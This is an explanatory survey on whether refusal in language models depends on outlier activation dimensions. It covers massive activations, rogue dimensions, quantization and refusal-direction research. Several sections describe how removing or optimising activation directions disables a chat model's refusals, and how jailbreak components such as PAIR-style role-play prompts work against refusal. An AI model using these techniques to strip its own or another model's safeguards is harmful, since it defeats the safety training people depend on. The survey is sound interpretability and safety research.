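# Do safety behaviours in language models depend on a few outlier activation dimensions?

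## What the question means: dimensions, directions and refusal

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. Engineers trying to make models cheaper to run found that a few positions in these lists hold numbers tens to thousands of times larger than the rest. Separately, researchers studying safety training found that a chat model will stop refusing harmful requests if they shift its activations in one particular way while it runs.

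A link between outlier dimensions and refusal would matter in practice. Companies often store models in coarsely rounded numbers to save memory, and a few very large values make that rounding much less accurate. If refusals depended on those values, routine compression might weaken a model's safety training, and damage to a handful of numbers might undo it. But "refusal depends on a few dimensions" can mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

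### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Each layer then adds to it twice, first from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time:

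x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the vector as a communication channel that, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

A dimension, or coordinate, is one numbered entry of an activation vector, for example entry 334 of 2,304. A direction is any vector of length one in the same space. Every dimension is also a direction, but nearly all directions mix several entries, and some mix all 2,304. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, measures how far an activation points along a direction. A direction is axis-aligned if most of its length lies in a few dimensions.

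### Why the axes should not matter, and why they do

In theory, the axes that define the entries are arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we rotate the whole stream by a matrix R, building R into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The rotations cancel, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one, but entry 334 is now a blend of all the old entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning no set of axes that is especially likely to carry meaning.

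If the residual stream had no preferred coordinates, large values would not concentrate in single entries. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that a random direction in d dimensions puts about 1/√d of its length on each coordinate, which is about 2% for 2,304 dimensions. Outliers in fixed coordinates are therefore a sign that something favours those coordinates, and there are four obvious candidates.

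One thing that makes the choice of axes matter is any operation that works on each entry separately. For example, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. MLPs apply functions of this kind to their neurons, which gives individual neurons a special status there, but the model doesn't apply them to the residual stream itself.

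The vector does pass through normalization, which rescales it before each block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation leaves unchanged. In a numerical check in *KroQuant* (2026), RMSNorm gave the same result with and without a random rotation, to within two millionths. With LayerNorm, an older version, the results differed by as much as 0.92, because it subtracts the average of the entries and multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. RMSNorm usually has such gains too. They make the result depend on the choice of axes, but one can fold them into the next weight matrix without changing what the model computes.

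The training algorithm is a more likely cause. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and uses it to scale that weight's updates. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring numbers individually and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Two rotated copies of the same model can therefore reach different solutions under Adam, but not under plain gradient descent. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the two models in a pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine their attention differed by 56%.

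Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the effect on the residual stream directly. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that is near 3 when a vector has no preferred axes. In small GPT-2 models, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Models trained with plain gradient descent also learned worst, so outliers might simply come with better training. But when they computed Adam's updates in rotated coordinates and changed the attention formula, kurtosis stayed near 3 with no loss of performance. Models therefore do not seem to need special axes to work well.

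Finally, outliers matter for number formats, because four bits can express only 16 levels. If one entry of 1,000 sets the range, the levels lie more than 130 apart and every entry near 1 becomes zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the rotation trick to avoid this. It folds the gains into the weights, rotates the stream so that no entry stands out, and only then rounds. The 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks it had seen no examples of. In exact arithmetic the rotated model and the original compute the same function, but rounding makes their outputs differ because it works on each coordinate separately.

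### The refusal direction

To look for refusal in the residual stream, researchers usually run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is called the refusal direction, but r includes any systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic, phrasing and length. A difference of averages also shows only a correlation. The model might represent harm along r while its refusals depend on something else.

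Steering is the test for that. The researcher changes the activations along r while the model runs, and watches whether behaviour changes with them. Adding a multiple of r to the activations of a harmless prompt asks whether r is enough to produce a refusal. Removing r asks whether the model needs it. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, removal replaces an activation x by

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

which deletes the part of x that points along r and leaves everything at right angles to it untouched.

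The classic result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It computed r from 128 prompts of each kind. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing this single direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that refusals did not fall simply because the models had stopped producing coherent text. Accuracy did drop on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods.

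Steering experiments need a control for the size of the push. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the broader behaviour of declining to answer, used random directions as a control in Qwen3-4B. Pushes along them had no clear systematic effect at any strength, though this rests on one run. The control rules out the idea that any push of that size would have the same effect, but it does little to rule out a role for outliers, because a random direction barely overlaps with any single coordinate. Adding a direction and removing it can also give conflicting results. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), adding a secondary direction in Qwen 3 8B produced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense.

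The 2024 finding comes from models that are now old. Arditi and colleagues called it an "existence proof" and warned that it might not carry over to other models and that the direction could represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later work has qualified the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, for instance, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But the claim that interventions on very few directions can control whether a model refuses has held up.

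### Four claims that sound alike

Arditi and colleagues wrote that a "one-dimensional subspace" mediates refusal. A reader who has just heard about outlier dimensions could easily take this to mean that refusal sits in one of them. It means only that refusal has one direction, which may run through every coordinate the model has. At least four separate claims are in play:

1. Refusal occupies few directions.
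2. Those directions are axis-aligned.
3. The axes they align with are the outlier dimensions.
4. Refusal needs the outlier dimensions in order to function, though they carry no information about harm.

A toy model with two coordinates shows the difference. The first coordinate is the outlier, with values around 50, and the average harmless activation is (50, 1).

If the average harmful activation is (52, 3), then r = (2, 2). Refusal occupies exactly one direction, so the first claim holds fully. But r lies at 45 degrees to both axes, with half its squared length on each coordinate, which is as far from axis-aligned as a direction in two dimensions can be. The first claim therefore does not imply the second. Rotating the model by 45 degrees would put r on a single axis without changing which requests it refuses.

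If the harmful average is instead (50, 3), then r = (0, 2). This direction is aligned with the ordinary axis, so the second claim holds but the third fails. For the third to hold, the harmful average would have to be something like (52, 1), with the whole difference in the outlier dimension.

The case of (50, 3) also shows how the fourth claim could be true. The outlier is 50 for both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless. After RMSNorm without gains, the second coordinate is about 0.03 for the harmless average and 0.08 for the harmful one, and a later layer can use that gap. Setting the outlier to zero changes the two vectors to (0, 1) and (0, 3), which RMSNorm turns into the same vector, (0, 1.41). Removing the outlier therefore erases the distinction, even though the outlier itself was the same for both. In a real model, thousands of other entries also contribute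 to the vector's size, so the collapse would be less complete, but the mechanism is the same.

Real outliers include rogue dimensions, which dominate similarity scores between activations, and massive activations. Massive activations fit the fourth claim better than the third. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that these values concentrate at a single token position, typically the first, and hardly change between inputs. A value that is the same for every prompt cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other to compute r. They also usually compute r at tokens after the user's request, far from the first token.

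### Which experiments bear on which claim

Steering along whole directions provides evidence only about the first claim. Removing r works the same way whether r is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread over many, so the 2024 experiments would have given the same results, apart from rounding error, in rotated copies of all 13 models.

Testing the second claim means comparing the entries of r with those of a random direction, which also vary in size. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the largest 55% or so of a random direction's entries hold 95% of its squared length. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as partially axis-aligned. In the four models it studies, however, 51% to 54% of the dimensions hold 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, which is barely distinguishable from a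 random direction. The paper also reports steering evidence, but the concentration figure by itself is weak evidence of axis alignment.

The first step in testing the third claim is to check whether the largest entries of r overlap with the model's outlier dimensions more than chance would allow. Sampling noise can produce such an overlap even if the outliers have nothing to do with harm. With 128 prompts in each set, the noise in each coordinate of the difference of averages is about an eighth of that coordinate's standard deviation. This is about 0.1 for an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, but 10 for an outlier with a standard deviation of 80, so r tends to have a large entry at the outlier. A better test is to steer with only the outlier entries of r, then with only the others, and compare both results with those from equally large sets of ordinary coordinates.

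Even a small entry in r̂ on an outlier dimension can distort a steering experiment. If r̂ has an entry of 0.05 on a dimension whose value is 1,000, that dimension alone adds 50 to the dot product. Removing the direction then subtracts that extra 50 times r̂ from the activation, which changes every coordinate where r̂ is nonzero. A drop in refusals could come from disturbing the outlier or from deleting a signal about harm, and the refusal rate would look the same in both cases.

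The fourth claim requires two results. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, should fail to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when given only the outlier dimensions, and refusal should break when a researcher removes those dimensions. The method of removal matters because setting an outlier to zero destroys its usual level, while fixing it at its average removes only the variation between prompts. In the toy model, setting the outlier to zero wipes out the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and fixing it at its average changes nothing, as expected if the model needs the dimension but stores no information about harm there. The researcher also has to check what else breaks. If grammar and arithmetic fail along with refusal, the model depends on its outliers generally, not just for safety.

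## What measurements show about outlier dimensions and their origin

Researchers have used the word "outlier" for at least four different things, found in different models using different measures. Some outliers have nearly the same value for every prompt, while others vary greatly from token to token. For refusal, this difference matters more than an outlier's size because it determines whether the outlier can appear in a refusal direction.

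### Outliers in BERT and in larger models

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in the weights of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of generating text. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and bias for each dimension. The researchers flagged a dimension if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. In BERT-base, two of the 768 dimensions met this test, 308 and 381. On encyclopedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the flagged dimensions.

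The cut-off is partly a convention. Kovaleva and colleagues relaxed it to a third of the layers for BERT-large, and to two standard deviations for the related model RoBERTa. They also noticed that two public copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, have outliers in different positions and with different signs, so the architecture doesn't determine the positions.

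A year later, outliers became an obstacle to running large models in 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that the usual rounding methods failed above a certain model size. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. They chose the magnitude of 6 because the damage from rounding disappeared when they kept every dimension with values that large in 16 bits.

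In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six dimensions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens affected rose from 35% to 75%. The rise looks sudden when plotted against model size, but it was smooth when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Outliers grew as models got better at prediction, and size was only one reason the models got better.

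Almost all of these outliers were one-sided, meaning that each dimension's values were either always positive or always negative. Such a dimension has a large fixed offset plus some variation, and only the variation can carry information about the prompt.

### How one dimension can dominate a similarity score

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to outliers through cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two activation vectors are. It is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

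cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, in which dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). A rogue dimension is one whose contribution is much larger than those of the other dimensions.

Suppose two tokens have the activations u = (50, 3, 1) and v = (50, −1, 3), where the first entry is rogue. The ordinary entries, (3, 1) and (−1, 3), are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. With the rogue entry included, both vectors have a squared length of 2,510. The three entries then contribute 0.996, −0.001 and 0.001 to the similarity, for a total of 0.996. If the ordinary entries of v were the opposite of those of u, so that v = (50, −3, −1), the similarity would still be 0.992.

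A few dimensions can account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity between a language model's token representations. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and ran them through four models with 768 dimensions each. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, no single dimension accounted for more than about 3%.

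A rogue dimension is fairly harmless if its value never changes, but worse if it varies. In the example above, where it is constant, it pushes every score towards 1, but the small remaining differences (0.996 against 0.992) still come from the ordinary entries. If v were instead (−50, 3, 1), its ordinary entries would match those of u exactly, yet the similarity would be −0.992.

To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension and checked whether the same pairs of tokens were still similar. In XLNet's last layer, the similarity scores computed without that dimension explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original scores. In layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 4.6%. Layer 11 of GPT-2 had three rogue dimensions of about equal weight. Deleting one of them left the figure at 96.7%, but deleting all three lowered it to 35.2%. So these dimensions vary strongly between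 tokens. However, they correlate with punctuation and the token's position in the text, which counts somewhat against the idea that they carry something like harm.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described more extreme activations. They call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the activations of all tokens at one layer). For a short sentence, a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. These occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

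These values are nearly constant across texts. Over 100 texts, the larger one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the other averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the variation was about 1% of the mean. By contrast, an ordinary entry might average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The massive values appear abruptly at layer 2 of the 7B model, hold steady until layer 30 and then fade.

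The tokens that have massive activations differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mixtral-8x7B, where they reach 7,100, they also occur on punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

In the two LLaMA2 models that Sun, Chen and colleagues tested, massive activations occur in different dimensions from the *LLM.int8()* outliers. Using the *LLM.int8()* definition, they found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these had massive activations. Overlap is unlikely because the definition requires a dimension to be large on at least 6% of tokens. That is about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096, while a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B occurs on only one or two.

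| Type | Size | Location | Variation with input | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT outlier dimensions (Kovaleva and colleagues) | LayerNorm gain and bias at least 3 standard deviations from average | 308 and 381 of 768 in BERT-base | Size differs by layer; 381 stands out only in layers 7 to 10 | Up to 95% |
| Rogue dimensions (Timkey and van Schijndel) | Average of 180 in XLNet's last layer, against about 0 elsewhere | One to five dimensions, such as 667 in XLNet | Strong; follows position and punctuation | Tokens in general |
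| *LLM.int8()* outliers (Dettmers and colleagues) | At least 6, and up to 20 times other dimensions | 6 dimensions in a 6.7B model | Fixed sign, variable size | About 75% |
| Massive activations (Sun, Chen and colleagues) | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B | About 5% of the mean in LLaMA2-7B, 1% in LLaMA2-13B | First token; in some models also punctuation and minor words |

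Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same criterion to 18 models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo-2-7B. In Google's Gemma-3 models, these activations exceeded the largest value a 16-bit floating-point number can hold, around 65,500.

### How a massive activation forms

Massive activations tend to occur on the same tokens as attention sinks. Each attention head's weights over the current token and those before it must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is useful to the head. In that case, much of the weight usually goes to the first token, whatever that token is. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink.

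*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how massive activations form and lead to sinks. The account starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns nearly any token towards one direction, called the trigger. When the researchers put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% developed massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that hardly appeared in the training data. Periods and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

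An early feed-forward block then amplifies the trigger. This block (the MLP) reads its input h through two separate matrices, passes one of the results through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and writes the product back through a third matrix. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to almost zero. Where it leaves its input roughly unchanged, the output is a product of two readings of the same vector, so it grows with the square of the input. For the few dimensions that become massive, the output is approximately

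output in dimension k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is the trigger direction and λₖ is an unusually large number that depends on the weights. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. The massive dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why they jump together and keep a fixed ratio to one another.

After that, the residual stream carries the value forward. Each later block typically adds an amount to these dimensions that is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the value already there. The value stays until one or a few blocks near the end cancel it by adding its opposite. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 creates the massive activations and block 62 removes them.

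Normalization then makes these tokens nearly identical. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507 in a vector of 4,096 entries. The vector's root-mean-square size is about 46, almost all of it due to those two entries. Dividing by 46 gives about 55 and −32 in the massive dimensions, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The information in the token's other entries almost vanishes, so the next block receives practically the same vector for every prompt.

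Attention sinks follow from this. A head compares the current token's query with the key of each token it can attend to. Since the first token's normalized vector hardly changes, its key hardly changes either. A sink forms only in heads where ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to any other, so attention goes to the first token by default.

Other groups have confirmed the outline and disputed some details. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced massive activations to one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B) and found that sinks begin in the next layer. They attributed part of the amplification to normalization, whose learned gains in that layer enlarge the first token more than the others before the feed-forward block does most of the amplifying.

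Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged and found that it held in only one of six models, LLaMA-2-7B. But they proved that even without this assumption, the output grows with the square of an input entry once that entry is large enough, because SiLU then passes some terms almost unchanged and blocks the rest.

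They also found a simpler trigger in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where massive activations depend on a single entry of the block's normalized input, number 894. In one example, this entry was 8.8 on the first token, while every other entry was below 2. Massive activations appeared when they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved to entry 894, but not when the largest value was in entry 0 or 1742.

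Forcing entry 894 on the first token to a strongly negative value made the massive activations disappear. The share of attention going to the first token then fell from 0.89 to 0.46, which is still a substantial attention sink. Massive activations evidently strengthen sinks in this model but are not their only cause.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, of 46%. A version trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context had a largest activation of 38,470 but a sink ratio of 13%. Another, with a different kind of normalization, had a largest activation of 153 and a sink ratio of 61%. Large activations can also arise without a feed-forward block. A model with only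 attention layers reached 637, though the activation built up over several layers.

### Why the values land in single dimensions

This account explains why some activations become so large, but not why the large value in LLaMA2-7B appears in entry 1415 instead of being spread over all 4,096 entries. In a rotated copy of the model, the same amplification would produce a vector of the same magnitude with no outlier.

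The optimizer explanation fills this gap. Elhage and colleagues reached it by ruling out other causes in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had activations above 6 in a typical layer. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike left the outliers as they were or made them slightly more extreme. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so limited numerical precision did not make the axes matter when the model ran.

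Elhage and colleagues then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used, not in the stream itself. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers mostly disappeared. That pattern fits a cause that acts on weights coordinate by coordinate and builds up over many layers. The optimizer Adam was the best remaining candidate, though they said they had not proved that it was the cause.

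Later tests varied the optimizer directly. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 12 million parameters showed the same result Kaul and colleagues found in small GPT-2 models trained with plain gradient descent. These models are small, but the explanation no longer rests only on ruling out alternatives.

McClendon and colleagues add evidence that the Adam optimizer may help keep outliers large once they exist. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Pythia-410m, an open model with published training checkpoints, the raw gradient pushed the weights behind the largest dimensions toward larger magnitudes with a strength of about 0.0001, far too little to resist a decay of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, which amplifies small but persistent gradients, the push was stronger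 than the decay. In their own smaller models, the peak size of massive activations varied with one over the square root of the decay, so cutting the decay to a quarter of its value would roughly double the peak. Similarly, in the 7-billion-parameter runs, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay.

Chance appears to determine which dimensions become outliers. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed, and found no overlap among their three largest dimensions (357, 130 and 966 in one; 110, 345 and 27 in another; 424, 584 and 216 in the third). In the run they followed closely, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

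A finding about one numbered dimension, such as entry 334, is not evidence about entry 334 in a separately trained model, even one with the same design. Since outliers settle early in pretraining, safety training doesn't create them. The refusal behaviour it teaches could still rely on them, as it could on anything else already in the model.

### Models trained without outliers

If outliers are a side effect of design choices, it should be possible to train good models without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried several changes in their 7-billion-parameter models:

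| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Query-key normalization rescales the vectors that attention compares. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current activation, so the model can reduce that output without sending the head's attention to a sink. With gates that did not depend on the current activation, the largest values were still between about 1,750 and 1,970, and most of the sinks remained.

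None of these changes made perplexity worse, which is good evidence that ordinary language modelling doesn't need values in the thousands. It is weaker evidence that models can do without outliers of any kind, because the largest activations in the table are all still far above the *LLM.int8()* threshold of 6.

Some results suggest that suppressing an outlier only moves it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into a scratch area and a protected channel that alone determines the output. If outliers arose because one stream had to serve both purposes, the protected channel should not have developed any. In a model with 290 million parameters, it still developed one on the first token. This outlier was smaller than in a standard model (7 times the median dimension, compared with 28) but more concentrated on that token. Query-key normalization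 reduced the ratio to 6.8 without any split. Vemula concludes that models probably need some such feature. But a ratio of 28 is far below 1,000, and massive activations may behave differently in larger models.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a similar displacement in a model with 24 billion parameters. With PreAffine, a method that adds learned scale factors, activation outliers surged in the first tenth of training, then shrank as a few of the scale factors grew large and replaced them. A gated form of normalization kept activations small throughout training. It also lost the least accuracy under 4-bit rounding, dropping 1.23 points, compared with 1.50 for gated attention and 2.76 for PreAffine.

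Other attempts change how training scales or updates the weights. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports models of 1 to 13 billion parameters without the outliers that standard models of the same sizes have at the inputs to their blocks. Outlier-safe pre-training applies the optimizer explanation most directly. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues replaced Adam in 2025 with an optimizer chosen to avoid preferred axes, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Fixes that work in one model don't always work in others. Giving attention extra learned keys and values had removed massive activations in GPT-2, but Owen and colleagues found it ineffective in some other cases.

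Neither Sun, Canziani and colleagues nor Vemula tested refusals or any other safety behaviour. They trained their models only to predict text, so there was no safety training to test. A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would give a standard model and an outlier-free one the same safety training, then compare how often they refuse and how easily steering changes their refusal rates. If the outlier-free model refused just as reliably, that would show that refusal does not require outliers in general, though a particular model might still depend on its own. A chat model built on OLMo-2-7B would be an easy place to start, at least for massive activations.

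### What cancels in a refusal direction

The measurements also limit which outliers can appear in the refusal direction r. Write the value of dimension k on one prompt as

xₖ = mₖ + δₖ

where mₖ is the average over all prompts and δₖ is that prompt's deviation from it. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes mₖ, however large it is:

rₖ = mean(δₖ on harmful prompts) − mean(δₖ on harmless prompts)

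For a massive activation on the first token, the cancellation is often exact. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its activations don't depend on the rest of the prompt. Chat prompts usually begin with the same start marker, and when they do, the first token's vector is identical for harmful and harmless requests. The same is true of any later token in a fixed template before the user's text.

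The cancellation is only approximate on a period or line break inside the request. The massive dimension's standard deviation there is 141, which is small relative to its average of 2,557 but far larger than an ordinary dimension's 0.5. With 128 prompts in each group, sampling noise alone would give the massive dimension an entry of around 18 in r, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary one. An outlier dimension can therefore vary little relative to its average and still have the largest entry in r.

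Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt, instead of choosing one, introduces another error. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 in dimension 1415 on the first token adds 128 to that dimension's average over a 20-token prompt, but only 102 over a 25-token prompt. If the harmful prompts were 20 tokens long and the harmless ones 25, r would have an entry of about 26 in that dimension purely because of the difference in length.

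Rogue dimensions and *LLM.int8()* outliers affect most tokens, probably including those at the end of the request, where researchers usually compute r. Because their values change with the input, they don't cancel in the subtraction that produces r, so they are the only outliers that could plausibly store a refusal signal. They could also enter r for reasons unrelated to refusal. If, say, the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones are mostly instructions that end in a period, a dimension that follows position and punctuation will differ between the two groups. A study that finds a large outlier entry in r should therefore report how much that dimension varies at the chosen token, and repeat the subtraction with prompts matched for length and punctuation.

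## How many directions and how many dimensions refusal occupies

A single direction can have components in every dimension, so directions and dimensions must be counted separately. Most research has counted directions, with results ranging from one to several dozen, largely because researchers have counted different things: directions that can switch refusal on and off, directions that separate one kind of refusal from another, and directions along which safety training moved the activations.

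### More than one direction works

The refusal direction r is a difference of averages, so it may not be the only direction that controls refusal, or the best one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for alternatives by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and adjusted it, keeping the model's weights fixed, until it met three goals. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

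In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, these optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as r or better, and did less damage. Removing r lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced this loss by 40% on average, so r evidently contains something besides refusal.

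Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole families of refusal directions. They defined a cone as every weighted sum of N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N in which no weight is negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The weights can't be negative, because if adding b₁ causes refusals, adding −b₁ should prevent them. The researchers looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal, and found some with up to five dimensions. Model size seems to matter. In the Qwen2.5 family, performance falls off faster in small models than in large ones as the cone gains dimensions, according to TUM's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*.

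Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because deleting one at one layer can change how strongly later layers write along the other. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't mean that a model has five refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met it. However, gradient descent finds directions that can switch refusal on or off, and the model may hardly use some of them on its own.

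Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, avoided that problem by studying what training changed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those afterwards. The map's strongest components are the directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations most.

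One component dominated and, in later layers, predicted whether the model would refuse. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. The weaker components tracked features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal. Another responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scenario and told the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing that component made the model stop refusing PAIR jailbreaks, which use this pattern, but it still refused the other types.

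The number of directions also varied by layer. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for the change in each of the first ten layers. The count peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the count kept rising through the last layer. These counts cover only what one round of fine-tuning changed. The model had already had safety training, so they exclude any refusal mechanisms that this round didn't change.

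### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as a request being incomplete or asking for something they cannot do. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, to −0.06, between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so most of the eleven are distinct but clearly related.

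Joad and colleagues compared the eleven directions on a test set they built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B refused exactly half of each group. A strong push along any of the directions made it refuse 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions also had similar effects when the push was weaker, except that those unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. They differed mainly in the style of refusal. One made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it give short, confused replies.

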